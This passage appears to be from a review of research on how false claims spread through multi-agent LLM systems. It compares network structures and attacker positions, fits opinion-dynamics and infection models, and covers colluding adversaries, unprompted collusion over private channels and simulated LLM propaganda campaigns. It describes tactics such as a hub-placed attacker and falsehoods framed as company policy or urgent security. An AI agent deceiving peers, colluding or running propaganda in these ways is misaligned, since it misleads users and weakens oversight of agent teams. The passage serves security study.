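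No other kind of position in these three structures gives the same values, and the published centralities also fit only the end of a chain, the root of a tree and the hub of a ten-link star. (The ring's published value of 0.400 would need 12 routes, one more than it has, but all positions in a ring are equivalent.)

An appendix to the paper confirms the inference. Its results on common sense for an attacker at the chain's "first node", the tree's "root" and the star's "center" exactly match the main results. The main comparison therefore varied the attacker's position as well as the structure, placing the attacker in the most remote position in the chain and in highly central ones in the tree and star.

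The next table compares the attacker's reach with the damage it did on facts. The fourth column is the attacker's share of the messages an honest agent reads each round, averaged over the five honest agents.

| Structure | Attacker's position | Average steps to an honest agent | Attacker's share of messages read | Accuracy lost on facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | End | 3.0 | 10% | 9.5 |
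| Complete graph | Any | 1.0 | 20% | 13.1 |
| Ring | Any | 1.8 | 20% | 13.7 |
| Tree | Root | 1.6 | 17% | 17.6 |
| Star (with an outer ring) | Hub | 1.0 | 33% | 26.1 |

The attacker is one step from every other agent in both the star and the complete graph, so its message reaches all of them directly, but it did twice as much damage in the star. Links between honest agents dilute that message, and each honest agent reads four honest answers in the complete graph but only two in this star.

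The tree did worse than the attacker's share would suggest, perhaps partly because three of its honest agents read only one other agent's messages. If that agent adopts the false answer, they have no honest source left.

#### Moving the attacker within a structure

The appendix also tests the attacker's position directly, and the results complicate this explanation. On common-sense questions, moving the attacker from the star's hub to an outer position raised final accuracy only from 53.5% to 55.5%. Moving it from the tree's root to the agent below changed accuracy by half a point. In the chain, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.5% when the attacker moved one place in from the end, although it then had two neighbours instead of one. The star remained the worst structure even when its hub was honest.

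This test left out the factual statements, on which the structures differed most. Its sample was also probably different from the main one, because some of its scores, such as 62.50%, cannot come from 127 questions answered by five agents in three runs.

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a more careful test, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found a large effect. They ran six agents for ten rounds on 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, and tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They used only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at the end of a run without an attacker, and counted how often an honest agent that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

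This happened in 65% of cases when the attacker was at the hub of a star, 33% in a complete graph and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. The star was therefore the most dangerous arrangement or the safest, depending on where the attacker was. The ranking was the same for all six models, though some were much more vulnerable than others.

The effect may be larger here because Abedini and colleagues used a plain star, where the outer agents receive messages only from the hub. In the version that Yu and colleagues tested, each outer agent also receives messages from two others, which can contradict the hub.

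Studies of errors that arise without an attacker also find that central agents pose the greater risk. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash form their own network. False claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often did not spread. True evidence also spread better from the centre, so limiting central agents' influence may also slow corrections.

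Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared communication structures for six agents running on different models. False claims spread least in a ring, more in a complete graph and most in a network dominated by hubs. The complete graph also ranked in the middle in the star comparison by Abedini and colleagues.

### Why did stereotypes and open harm hardly spread?

False facts were one of three attacks in *NetSafe*. In the second, Yu and colleagues gave the agents 103 stereotypes to judge and had the attacker defend them. With one attacker, the honest agents finished at least 99.8% accurate in every structure. With two, the lowest accuracy was 95.2%, in the tree. The honest agents sometimes persuaded the attacker, whose accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete graph.

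This resistance may not extend to other models. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on the stereotypes fell from about 96% to about 70% in the chain, the tree and the complete graph, mostly in the first exchange. But Yu and colleagues report no run without an attacker for this model, so discussion alone could have caused some of the drop.

The third attack placed one honest agent in a complete graph with five agents that had malicious personas. All six ran on GPT-3.5. The attackers received harmful requests from AdvBench. A moderation tool scored their messages at 0.920 for toxicity on average, compared with 0.097 for the honest agent's. Yu and colleagues call this resistance to bias and harm "aggregation safety" and attribute it to the safety training of the individual models.

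The evidence on harm is weaker than these scores suggest, because the honest agent was only asked to take part in a discussion and never received the harmful request. In the example Yu and colleagues print, it keeps recommending teamwork and ethical awareness. The low score shows that it did not volunteer anything harmful, but not that it would have refused to help if asked.

These results seem to conflict with the persona attacks on ChatDev, where Tian and colleagues found that one malicious chief product officer was enough to stop the system refusing most harmful requests. But an agent in *NetSafe* receives other agents' answers as peers' opinions and is told to keep its own answer if it still thinks it right, whereas a ChatDev programmer is expected to carry out a superior's instructions. The studies also counted different things, since a persona attack on ChatDev can succeed through the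 malicious agent's own output, while *NetSafe* scored only the honest agents' words.

How easily an agent can recognise the harm probably matters too. A claim about all men or all parents is easy to recognise as a stereotype, but part of a harmful project can look like ordinary work to a programmer. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* provides some support for this. It compares a star, a chain and a mesh (in which agents work as equals without a coordinator), while keeping the specialist roles and private memories the same.

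In one of the paper's test environments, the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent, which completed 10.0%. The mesh refused 78.0% of the tasks at the planning stage. The paper suggests this is because each agent in a mesh can see the whole goal and recognise that it is harmful, while the specialists in a star see only small instructions from the coordinator. More contact between agents may therefore help when they can recognise what is wrong, even though it also exposes them to falsehoods they can't recognise.

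None of this isolates the effect of rank. A direct test would be to send the same harmful content to the same honest agent, once as a colleague's opinion and once as a manager's instruction.

### Is a hierarchy the safest structure or the most dangerous?

Zhu and colleagues also compared six structures in *MASTER*. On average, attacks succeeded most often in a hierarchy, followed by a complete graph, and least often in a chain. Structure mattered little with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but a lot with Llama 3 70B.

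Huang and colleagues, by contrast, recommended hierarchies as the most resilient structure. *MASTER*'s definition of "hierarchy" helps explain the disagreement. In its hierarchy, one agent is linked to all the others, who are also linked to their neighbours. This is almost the same shape as the star in *NetSafe*, which also did worst. The attack in *MASTER* always entered through the central agent, and the attacker in *NetSafe* was also at the hub.

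In most of Huang and colleagues' tests, the faulty agent was a worker, and an honest judge or critic could reject its work. A hierarchy can therefore contain a fault that starts near the bottom but still spread one that starts at the top.

*MASTER* is also a poor test of whether agents persuade each other, because every agent reads the attack text directly once a message has activated that agent. If the first of a team's five agents is at one end of the chain, as seems likely from its number, the agent at the other end becomes active only in the fifth round, whereas all five agents in the hierarchy are active by the second. A chain delivers the attack more slowly, which gives a monitor more time to notice it, but doesn't make the agents better at resisting it.

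The teams' work may also have differed between structures, because a language model chose a structure to suit each request and assigned roles to fit it. Unless Zhu and colleagues then rebuilt every team in all six structures, some of the difference in attack success between structures could come from the kind of work the teams did. That could matter a good deal, because attacks succeeded most often against teams that managed data and least often against teaching teams.

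### How can a chain be both the safest and the most fragile?

The answer depends largely on whether a study scores individual agents or the outcome of the whole task.

| Study | What it counts | Result for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, *NetSafe* | Average accuracy of the honest agents | Safest on facts and common sense |
| Zhu and colleagues, *MASTER* | Harmful replies by individual agents | Safest |
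| Huang and colleagues, MAS-Resilience | Quality of the finished product | Most fragile on average |
| Zhou and colleagues, *When Messages Go Wrong* | Success of the whole task | Failed nearly every time, like the hierarchy |
| *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* | Harmful tasks completed | Riskiest in two environments |

Suppose the attacker at the end of a six-agent chain always converts its neighbour but nobody else. One honest agent in five is wrong, so joint accuracy falls by 20 points, and the group still looks fairly safe. If the same six agents were stages in a production line, the neighbour's error would pass into the next stage's work and could ruin the final product.

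The chains also differed. Messages in the *NetSafe* chain run in both directions, so the attacker's neighbour keeps receiving the right answer from its other side. In the linear teams that Huang and colleagues tested, messages run only one way. Every agent in *NetSafe* also answers the same question, so several independent attempts remain even if one agent is misled. A linear team usually has only one coder, whose work a single error can ruin.

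The stage at which a failure occurs also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' administrative tasks, the sequential and hierarchical systems always failed when the final handover of evidence disappeared. When an observation disappeared one stage earlier, they still succeeded in 34.7% to 75.9% of runs, depending on the model.

Structure also mattered much more than the choice of model in this study. Over the wider set of tasks, switching to the flat system, which has a second path for evidence, rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for switching to another model.

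In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, the chain completed more harmful tasks than the mesh or the star, even though roles and memories were the same in every structure. In one environment, the chain completed 42.5% of harmful tasks, compared with 20.6% for the mesh and 17.5% for the star. On OS-Harm, a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, the figures were 15.9% for the chain, 13.6% for the mesh and 9.1% for the star. A single agent completed 4.5%, less than any of these teams.

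The studies in the table differ in many ways, so the pattern alone can't prove that the choice of measure explains their disagreement. *Colosseum* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it uses both kinds of measure in the same experiment. Agents had to schedule meetings while several adversaries kept repeating one false claim about a colleague, such as that the colleague was away all week. In most structures, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries, but the quality of the final schedule changed less. When each adversary instead lied about a different colleague, the false claims spread less but schedule quality fell more.

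## Can the spread of a belief between agents be predicted?

A simple formula can usually rank an attacker's possible positions by how dangerous they are, but predicting where a group's opinion will settle is much harder. The formula comes from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, published in 1990 to describe how people in a group change their minds. Abedini and colleagues applied the model to LLM agents and tested its predictions in their experiment with attackers in stars and complete graphs.

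### The update rule

The model treats an opinion as a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. Let bᵢ(t) be agent i's opinion in round t, and sᵢ its prior belief, which is what it thought before the discussion. In each round the agent updates by the rule

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

The three terms pull the agent back towards its prior belief, keep part of its current view, and move it towards the average view of its peers. The weights are:

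- **Stubbornness**, γᵢ, is the agent's attachment to its prior belief.
- **Peer resistance**, αᵢ, is how far it keeps its current view when it hears others.
- The **trust weight**, wᵢⱼ, is the share of agent i's attention to its peers that goes to agent j. An agent's trust weights add up to 1.

With γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2, each term gets a weight of one third. If such an agent began 80% sure of an answer, is now 60% sure, and has peers who average 30%, its next opinion is (80 + 60 + 30)/3, or about 57%.

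A link between two agents does not determine the trust weight. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the messages an agent can see from the influence those messages have on it.

After enough rounds, opinions stop changing. Setting bᵢ(t+1) equal to bᵢ(t) reduces the rule to

bᵢ = (1 − ψᵢ)sᵢ + ψᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ, where ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

The quantity ψ is the agent's **susceptibility**, the weight its final opinion gives to its peers' views rather than its own prior. The agent in the example has a susceptibility of 0.5. If an agent has no attachment to its prior (γ = 0), then ψ = 1 for every α below 1, so resistance to peers only delays its change of mind.

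### Why can one stubborn agent win over a whole group?

If the honest agents are wholly agreeable (γ = 0 and α below 1) and one attacker never changes its opinion, every honest agent the attacker can reach, directly or through others, ends up with that opinion.

The argument starts with the honest agent whose settled opinion is furthest from the attacker's. That opinion is an average of its peers' opinions, none of which is further away, so all of them must be equally far away. The same is true of those peers' own peers, and so on along the links until the chain reaches the attacker, whose distance is zero. The largest distance must therefore also be zero. The attacker only needs to keep its opinion fixed and have some trust from at least one agent, so it can succeed without special competence or reputation.

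This result describes the long run, but real conversations are short. With six agents, α = 0.5 and equal trust in all peers, an attacker at the hub of a star halves the gap between its opinion and the honest agents' opinions every round. The gap shrinks by only 10% a round in a complete graph, and by about 5% when the attacker is at a leaf (an outer position in the star). After ten rounds, the honest agents have moved about 65% of the way to the attacker's opinion in the complete graph, and about 40% when the attacker is at a leaf.

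If the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, the attacker can no longer bring them fully to its own opinion. Opinions settle at a compromise that gives some weight to every agent's prior. The group may then never agree, even without an attacker.

### How much of the final opinion does the attacker control?

Abedini and colleagues define the attacker's share as the weight of its opinion in the average of all N final opinions. They assume that the attacker never changes its opinion and that all honest agents have the same ψ. Let w be the trust weight that an honest agent gives the attacker.

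The complete graph shows how the formulas arise. Let x be the weight of the attacker's opinion in an honest agent's final view. The honest agent hears the attacker with weight w and other honest agents, who have also moved by x, with weight 1 − w. So

x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x], which gives x = ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)]

Averaging over the attacker and the N − 1 honest agents gives the share in the second row below. The numbers are for N = 6, ψ = 0.5 and w = 0.2. This value of w is the trust weight if an agent treats its five peers equally.

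| Attacker's position | Attacker's share of the final opinion | Share in the example | Weight in the average honest agent's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Complete graph | 1/N + (N − 1)ψw / (N[1 − ψ(1 − w)]) | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Leaf of a star | 1/N + ψw[1 + (N − 2)ψ] / (N[1 − ψ²(1 − w)]) | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The hub formula doesn't contain w because the outer agents listen only to the hub. A leaf attacker has to persuade the hub before it can affect anyone else, so its influence passes through two susceptible agents and ψ is squared. The three positions rank in the same order for any ψ and w between 0 and 1.

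One sixth of each share is the attacker's own unchanged opinion. The last column excludes it, which makes the gaps between positions much wider. A hub attacker has three times as much weight in honest agents' views as an attacker in a complete graph.

Abedini and colleagues measured attack success rates of 65%, 33% and 24% in the same three positions. These are close to the shares in the example only by coincidence, because the example's value of ψ is arbitrary and the success rates count changed answers. The experiment supports only the order of the positions, as do the results on facts in *NetSafe*.

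#### When does the attacker dominate?

Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker dominates when its share exceeds one half. The conditions are:

- **Hub:** ψ > (N − 2) / [2(N − 1)]
- **Complete graph:** w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ)
- **Leaf:** w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / [2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²]

With six agents, a hub attacker dominates once ψ exceeds 0.4. At ψ = 0.5, an attacker in a complete graph needs a trust weight above two thirds to dominate, more than three times its equal share. A leaf attacker would need a weight of 1.5, but trust weights cannot exceed 1, so it can dominate only if ψ is above about 0.59.

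An attacker can dominate in this sense without any honest agent changing its answer. Suppose ψ is 0.45 and the honest outer agents began certain of the right answer. The hub attacker's share is 0.54, so it dominates, yet every honest agent still gives the right answer a probability of 55%. The average passes one half only because it includes the attacker's own opinion. Honest agents that were less sure at the start could switch sooner.

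#### Does a larger group help?

With ψ still at 0.5, the attacker's share changes as follows.

| Attacker's position | 6 agents, w = 0.2 | 20 agents, w = 0.2 | 20 agents, equal trust | No limit on size, w = 0.2 | No limit on size, equal trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Complete graph | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0 |

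Abedini and colleagues describe adding honest agents as a powerful way to make a group more robust. In the model, extra agents protect the others only if they also draw trust away from the attacker. If a complete graph grows from six agents to twenty and the honest agents still give the attacker a weight of 0.2, the attacker's share falls only because it is a smaller fraction of the group. Each honest agent still ends up a sixth of the way towards the attacker's view. Extra agents can't draw trust away from an attacker at the hub of a star, so its share never falls below ψ. In runs with four to eight agents, larger groups generally resisted better, and the benefit was smallest against a hub attacker.

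### How well does the model fit real groups?

The agents in these experiments exchanged arguments for ten rounds and reported a probability for each of five answers in every round. They did not use the update rule themselves. Abedini and colleagues later looked for the values of stubbornness, peer resistance and trust that brought the rule's predictions closest to the reported probabilities. They did this for all six models and both sets of questions from their attack experiment.

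The fitted probabilities were typically off by 4 to 14 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.0016 to 0.020). The fit accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in opinions (R²). It was best for Gemini 3 Flash and worst for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model.

A model with adjustable weights can fit a conversation without being able to predict how it continues, so the model was also fitted to the opinions up to round 7 and used to predict rounds 8 to 10. R² for these predictions was between 0.77 and 0.97. Updating the weights after each new round improved the predictions, which suggests that the weights drift during a conversation, although the model assumes they are fixed.

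These scores may overstate the model's predictive ability for two reasons. Most groups settle in under ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing would change after round 7 might also do well. The prompts also instructed highly agreeable agents to shift 70–80% towards a peer who gave any reasoning, and moderately agreeable ones to shift 30–40% if a peer exposed a real gap in their argument. Some of the regularity that the model captures may come from these instructions.

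Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used a harder test, scoring predictions of the change from one round to the next. Three agents in a one-way ring diagnosed diseases from symptoms, with 30 runs for each of three LLMs. The Friedkin-Johnsen model described the changes poorly in the runs used for fitting (R² of 0.30 to 0.37) and hardly predicted them in new runs of the same cases (R² of 0.04 to 0.12).

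#### A prediction that failed

In the model, an attacker's share always rises with ψ, so more agreeable agents should be easier to mislead. The detailed results of Abedini and colleagues contradict this for two of their six models. In complete graphs, GPT-5 mini agents abandoned a right answer in 2.5% of cases when told to be highly agreeable, and in 15.5% when told to be moderately agreeable. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 4.5% and 13.8%. (A caption calls the trait stubbornness, but the attacker's settings show that it must be agreeableness.)

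A likely reason is that a very agreeable agent with one attacker and four honest peers goes along with the majority. The update rule can't represent this, because each peer has the same pull on an agent whether or not other peers agree with that peer. When the attacker was at the hub, the outer agents had no majority to follow, and highly agreeable agents were more vulnerable in both models, as predicted.

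#### Why averaging is the wrong rule for some discussions

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule calculates each agent's confidence in an answer as an average, which can't exceed the highest number that goes into it. Under this rule, no agent can therefore become more confident in an answer than the most confident agent was at the start. Pokharel and Dantu often saw agents exceed this limit for the correct diagnosis, especially with Llama 3.1 70B.

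This can be sound reasoning, since agents who agree because of independent evidence should become more confident than any of them was alone. A rule that only averages treats such evidence the same as repetition.

Agents can also move away from a peer's view. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how far each agent moved as a fraction of its distance from the peer's opinion, using eight small models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters in 73,080 controlled exchanges. Averaging requires a fraction between 0 and 1, but some were negative, and others put the agent outside the range of the opinions on view. The fraction also depended on how the peer worded its message, so the trust weight is not a fixed property of a link. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) extends the Friedkin-Johnsen approach so that each agent's influence can vary with the question.

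### Where does a group's opinion settle?

The oldest of these models, published by Morris DeGroot in 1974, has no pull towards a prior. Each agent just takes a weighted average of the opinions it sees, which may include its own:

bᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

In a connected group where at least one agent gives its own opinion some weight, everyone converges on a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which central agents count for more. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents started out for, against or neutral on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism, and talked for 80 rounds. Another model scored their messages from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

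The agents usually reached near-agreement, but DeGroot's model was very bad at predicting what they would agree on. Its typical error was 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. It picked the right one of the three positions 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

The model did predict how fast the agents would agree. In it, disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute size) of the table of trust weights. If |λ₂| is 0.8, disagreement halves about every three rounds, and if it is 0.9, about every seven. |λ₂| is usually smaller in better-connected groups, so they usually agree faster. The measured times were close to the predicted ones.

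Groups failed to reach the predicted opinion because the models had biases. Agents that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, and even groups with a large majority in favour could turn against it. Opinions on veganism drifted towards support instead.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model also fits this result poorly if the priors are the positions that the experimenters assigned. Those priors should keep their influence on the final opinions, but Yazici and colleagues found that the outcome hardly depended on them. The model fits better if the prior includes what the LLM learned in training, as Abedini and colleagues allow, but then researchers can't determine the prior from an agent's first message.

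Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, 2026) simulated debates on contested topics with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and compared how well several update rules predicted the agents' opinions. Adding a pull towards an opinion that depended on the model and the topic, but not on the agent's starting position, reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

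Pokharel and Dantu tried adding a separate term for each agent's hidden pull. On new runs, this raised the R² for Llama 3.1 70B from 0.04 to 0.44, made little difference for Qwen3-32B, and made predictions for gpt-oss-20b much worse. The classical rules may be enough when a model has little leaning on the topic. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) deliberately used a neutral topic and reports that both DeGroot's model and the Friedkin-Johnsen model captured how opinions changed.

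Agents that share a leaning can reach false conclusions as a group without any attacker. Dhayalkar used his measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the populations became confident of false claims regardless of the network's structure. The network's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how quickly opinions mix, explained almost none of the variation in the outcome.

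The title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* is too strong, though. In DeGroot's model, connectivity was only ever supposed to determine how quickly agents agree, not which opinion they agree on. Position also clearly matters when one attacker sits at a hub, which is a different problem from every agent drifting in the same direction.

### Can a falsehood be modelled as an infection?

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, start from a different picture. What spreads in their model is an "atomic falsehood", a single claim that contradicts the facts or the evidence an agent has been given. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or relies on it, and quoting the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. Then

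pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)pᵢ(t) + (1 − pᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βpⱼ(t))]

The product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one infected peer passes the claim on in a round, and δ is the chance that an infected agent drops it. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads messages from one infected peer has a 37% chance of infection in a round. The chance is 60% with two infected peers and 75% with three.

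In the infection model, peers who have not adopted the claim have no effect, so extra links only add routes for infection. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, these peers dilute the attacker's influence, so extra links between honest agents can make a group safer. The Friedkin-Johnsen model seems better suited to questions that every agent has answered for itself, and the infection model to details that nobody but the attacker has a view on, such as which data source a project uses.

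While few agents are infected, the number of infections is multiplied by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. It grows if

βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix, a measure of how strongly the links multiply whatever passes along them. For five agents it is 4 in a complete graph and 2 in a star.

The condition fails for a one-way chain of agents. The spectral radius is zero in any workflow where messages never return to an earlier agent, so the condition never predicts growth there. Yet in the test by Xie and colleagues, the infection reached 92% of agents in such a chain. A claim can ruin the chain's work by passing from each stage to the next, even if it never multiplies.

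#### What the tests measured

To calibrate the model, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each of four communication structures. The mean squared error was at most 0.0045, but they fitted two parameters to only four points on each curve. The test also measured copying, which an agent can do without believing anything. On records of real attacks, the mean squared error averaged 0.029, which is equivalent to being off by about 17 percentage points.

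The fitted δ never exceeded 0.025 in the codeword test, so infected agents almost never recovered. At such low values, any structure with a loop satisfies the growth condition, and the test could not show whether falsehoods die out below the threshold. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

Their other experiments are more informative. The researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the first or central agent in six popular frameworks. The notice reached every agent in five of them and 89% of agents in the sixth, LangChain, even though some teams included a reviewer. In two frameworks with a star structure, an error introduced at the hub reached every agent, while one introduced at a leaf reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

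When the falsehood came in an ordinary message, a plainly stated claim rarely reached the final product, but the same kind of claim presented as company policy or an urgent security matter did so in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks. β therefore depends on the message as well as the model, and a value measured with a neutral codeword cannot predict how often a persuasive lie will succeed.

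The sixth framework, CrewAI, let through only 32% to 52% of these messages, whereas LangGraph let through at least 98%. Both have a star structure, so the difference must come from something the graph leaves out. Xie and colleagues suggest that it comes from the rules each framework uses to coordinate its agents and route their messages.

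## What changes when attackers coordinate or messages copy themselves?

A lone attacker faces two limits. Honest agents outnumber it, and its falsehood travels further only if some of them repeat it. Attackers who work together weaken the first limit. In *NetSafe*'s complete graph, for example, adding a second attacker reduced accuracy on facts more than adding the first did. A message that includes an order to forward it weakens the second limit, because an agent can forward a message without believing it.

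### One lie from many agents, or many lies

In the meeting-scheduling test in *Colosseum*, a lie that several adversaries repeated spread further than lies about different colleagues, but did less damage to the schedule. The paper's tasks have a known best result, so the damage can be expressed as regret:

regret = F(x*) − F(x)

F is the group's score, x is the set of decisions the agents made, and x* is the best set they could have made. Regret is then scaled to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

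The scheduling agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini and communicated over a complete graph, a chain, a star or one of three kinds of random network. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts something similar to the roughly proportional rise in belief as more adversaries repeated one lie. In a complete graph of six agents with a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal trust in all peers, k attackers with the same opinion have a combined weight in an honest agent's final view of

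k / (k + 5)

That is 17% for one attacker, 29% for two and 38% for three.

A shared lie probably did less damage than lies about different colleagues because it mainly affects the meetings that one colleague should attend, however many agents believe it. Lies about different colleagues put more of the schedule at risk, though each had only one source. The paper also suggests that honest agents in the complete graph and the star could check a claim with others nearby, since no two agents there are more than two steps apart.

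False beliefs and worse performance are therefore separate harms, and a test that measures only one can miss the other. A false belief that does little harm now may do more later, because agents can save it to memory and use it in another task.

The agents seem to have believed the lies largely because they had nothing to check them against. In a follow-up test, false claims succeeded in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when every agent's prompt included a reliable record of the colleague's availability. The adversaries lied about as often in both conditions.

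The damage colluding saboteurs do depends on what they control as well as how many there are. In a simulated hospital, regret was normally 0.04 to 0.09. When one of the saboteurs controlled the shared medical supplies, it rose to 0.16 to 0.30. When they ran only ordinary departments, it rose to 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and hardly at all with Kimi K2.

Colluders can also get in each other's way. When agents shared out software tasks, claiming authority or trading favours sometimes left the colluders with more than 2.5 times as much regret as using no persuasion tactic, because they went after the same task. (These figures come from five runs each, so they are rough.)

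### Do agents team up without being told to?

The adversaries in those tests had instructions to collude. *Colosseum* also examines whether honest agents start to collude when they have the chance. In tests of 19 models, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting a use for it, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel.

A language model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The channel did not reliably help the pair outperform their colleagues, as their advantage increased for only 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. When the pair were instructed to maximise their joint reward, their advantage increased for 15 models.

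Even the rise in the ratings may overstate the problem. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, two agents agree to avoid duplicating work, which is what a good team should do. One of the three rating scales also lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so agents may score higher simply because their channel is private.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that already shared a harmful goal. It attracted attention in March 2026, when the University of Southern California publicised it as evidence that agents can coordinate propaganda without human direction.

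The simulated social network was modelled on X and had 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were propaganda operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who the other operators were. In the third, they also held a strategy session every five rounds, in which each operator proposed ideas and a separate agent combined them into a plan. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

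| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Teammates known, with strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that were of one another's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of links among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
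| Average number of posts in a cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents who know their teammates coordinate nearly as much as agents who plan together. This is true of the first two rows, but for re-shares by ordinary users and cascade size, knowing teammates gave only about 60% of the gain that came with strategy sessions.

The comparison has a more serious problem. The main text says the agents received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but an appendix says the prompt naming the teammates also included explicit instructions to coordinate. The second condition therefore can't show the effect of the names alone.

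In the first condition, operators who did not know who their teammates were still gave them 82% of their re-shares, compared with the 18% expected if they had chosen at random among the other 49 accounts. They could probably recognise useful posts by the hashtag, and ten copies of one model with the same instructions tend to act alike anyway. A campaign can therefore look organised even if its members have never communicated about it.

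Some of what the operators did went beyond their goal. They reused messages that had done well and re-shared posts because teammates had engaged with them. One operator explained that another retweet "could help increase its visibility". In the strategy sessions, they proposed promoting their most successful posts, agreeing on key phrases, and pairing members with complementary strengths.

The ordinary users were LLM agents too, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond. It also measured the hashtag's spread, but an agent can use a hashtag without supporting the campaign. Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results, and that Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stressed that the study was only a simulation.

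### How much influence survives a relay?

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measured agents' opinions over 4,400 simulated runs. In each run, 18 to 42 agents discussed one of 55 policy statements over one of five networks copied from real Twitter connections. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models. One persuader argued for the statement in every run, and in half of the runs a second persuader argued against it.

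After each of ten rounds, every other agent rated its agreement by choosing one of seven options. The researchers turned the probabilities that the model assigned to these options into a single number:

b = Σₖ pₖ(k − 1)/6

Here pₖ is the probability of option k, so b runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Dense connections made a lone persuader less effective, but made the first persuader more effective when it had a rival. In the densest network, 22% to 52% of agents moved at least 0.10 towards a lone persuader, compared with 69% to 83% in the four sparser networks. With a rival present, 49% to 68% of agents moved towards the first persuader in the densest network, compared with 37% to 55% in the others.

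This comparison uses only one dense network, which may have differed from the others in more than density. The researchers also based each agent's starting opinion on its position in the network. Agents closer to a lone persuader started with more favourable opinions, up to 0.9, so they had less room to move.

When an opponent was added, the agents' opinions ended, on average, close to the model's own leaning on the topic rather than becoming neutral, much as Yazici and colleagues found. Individual agents could still end far apart. With GPT-4o, the share of agents that finished opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two.

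The study also compared messages read directly from a persuader with those relayed by other agents. In runs with two persuaders, direct messages were associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.32 towards the persuader's side over ten rounds. Relayed messages favouring the persuader who argued against the statement were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. Those favouring the other persuader had a detectable effect in only two of the four models.

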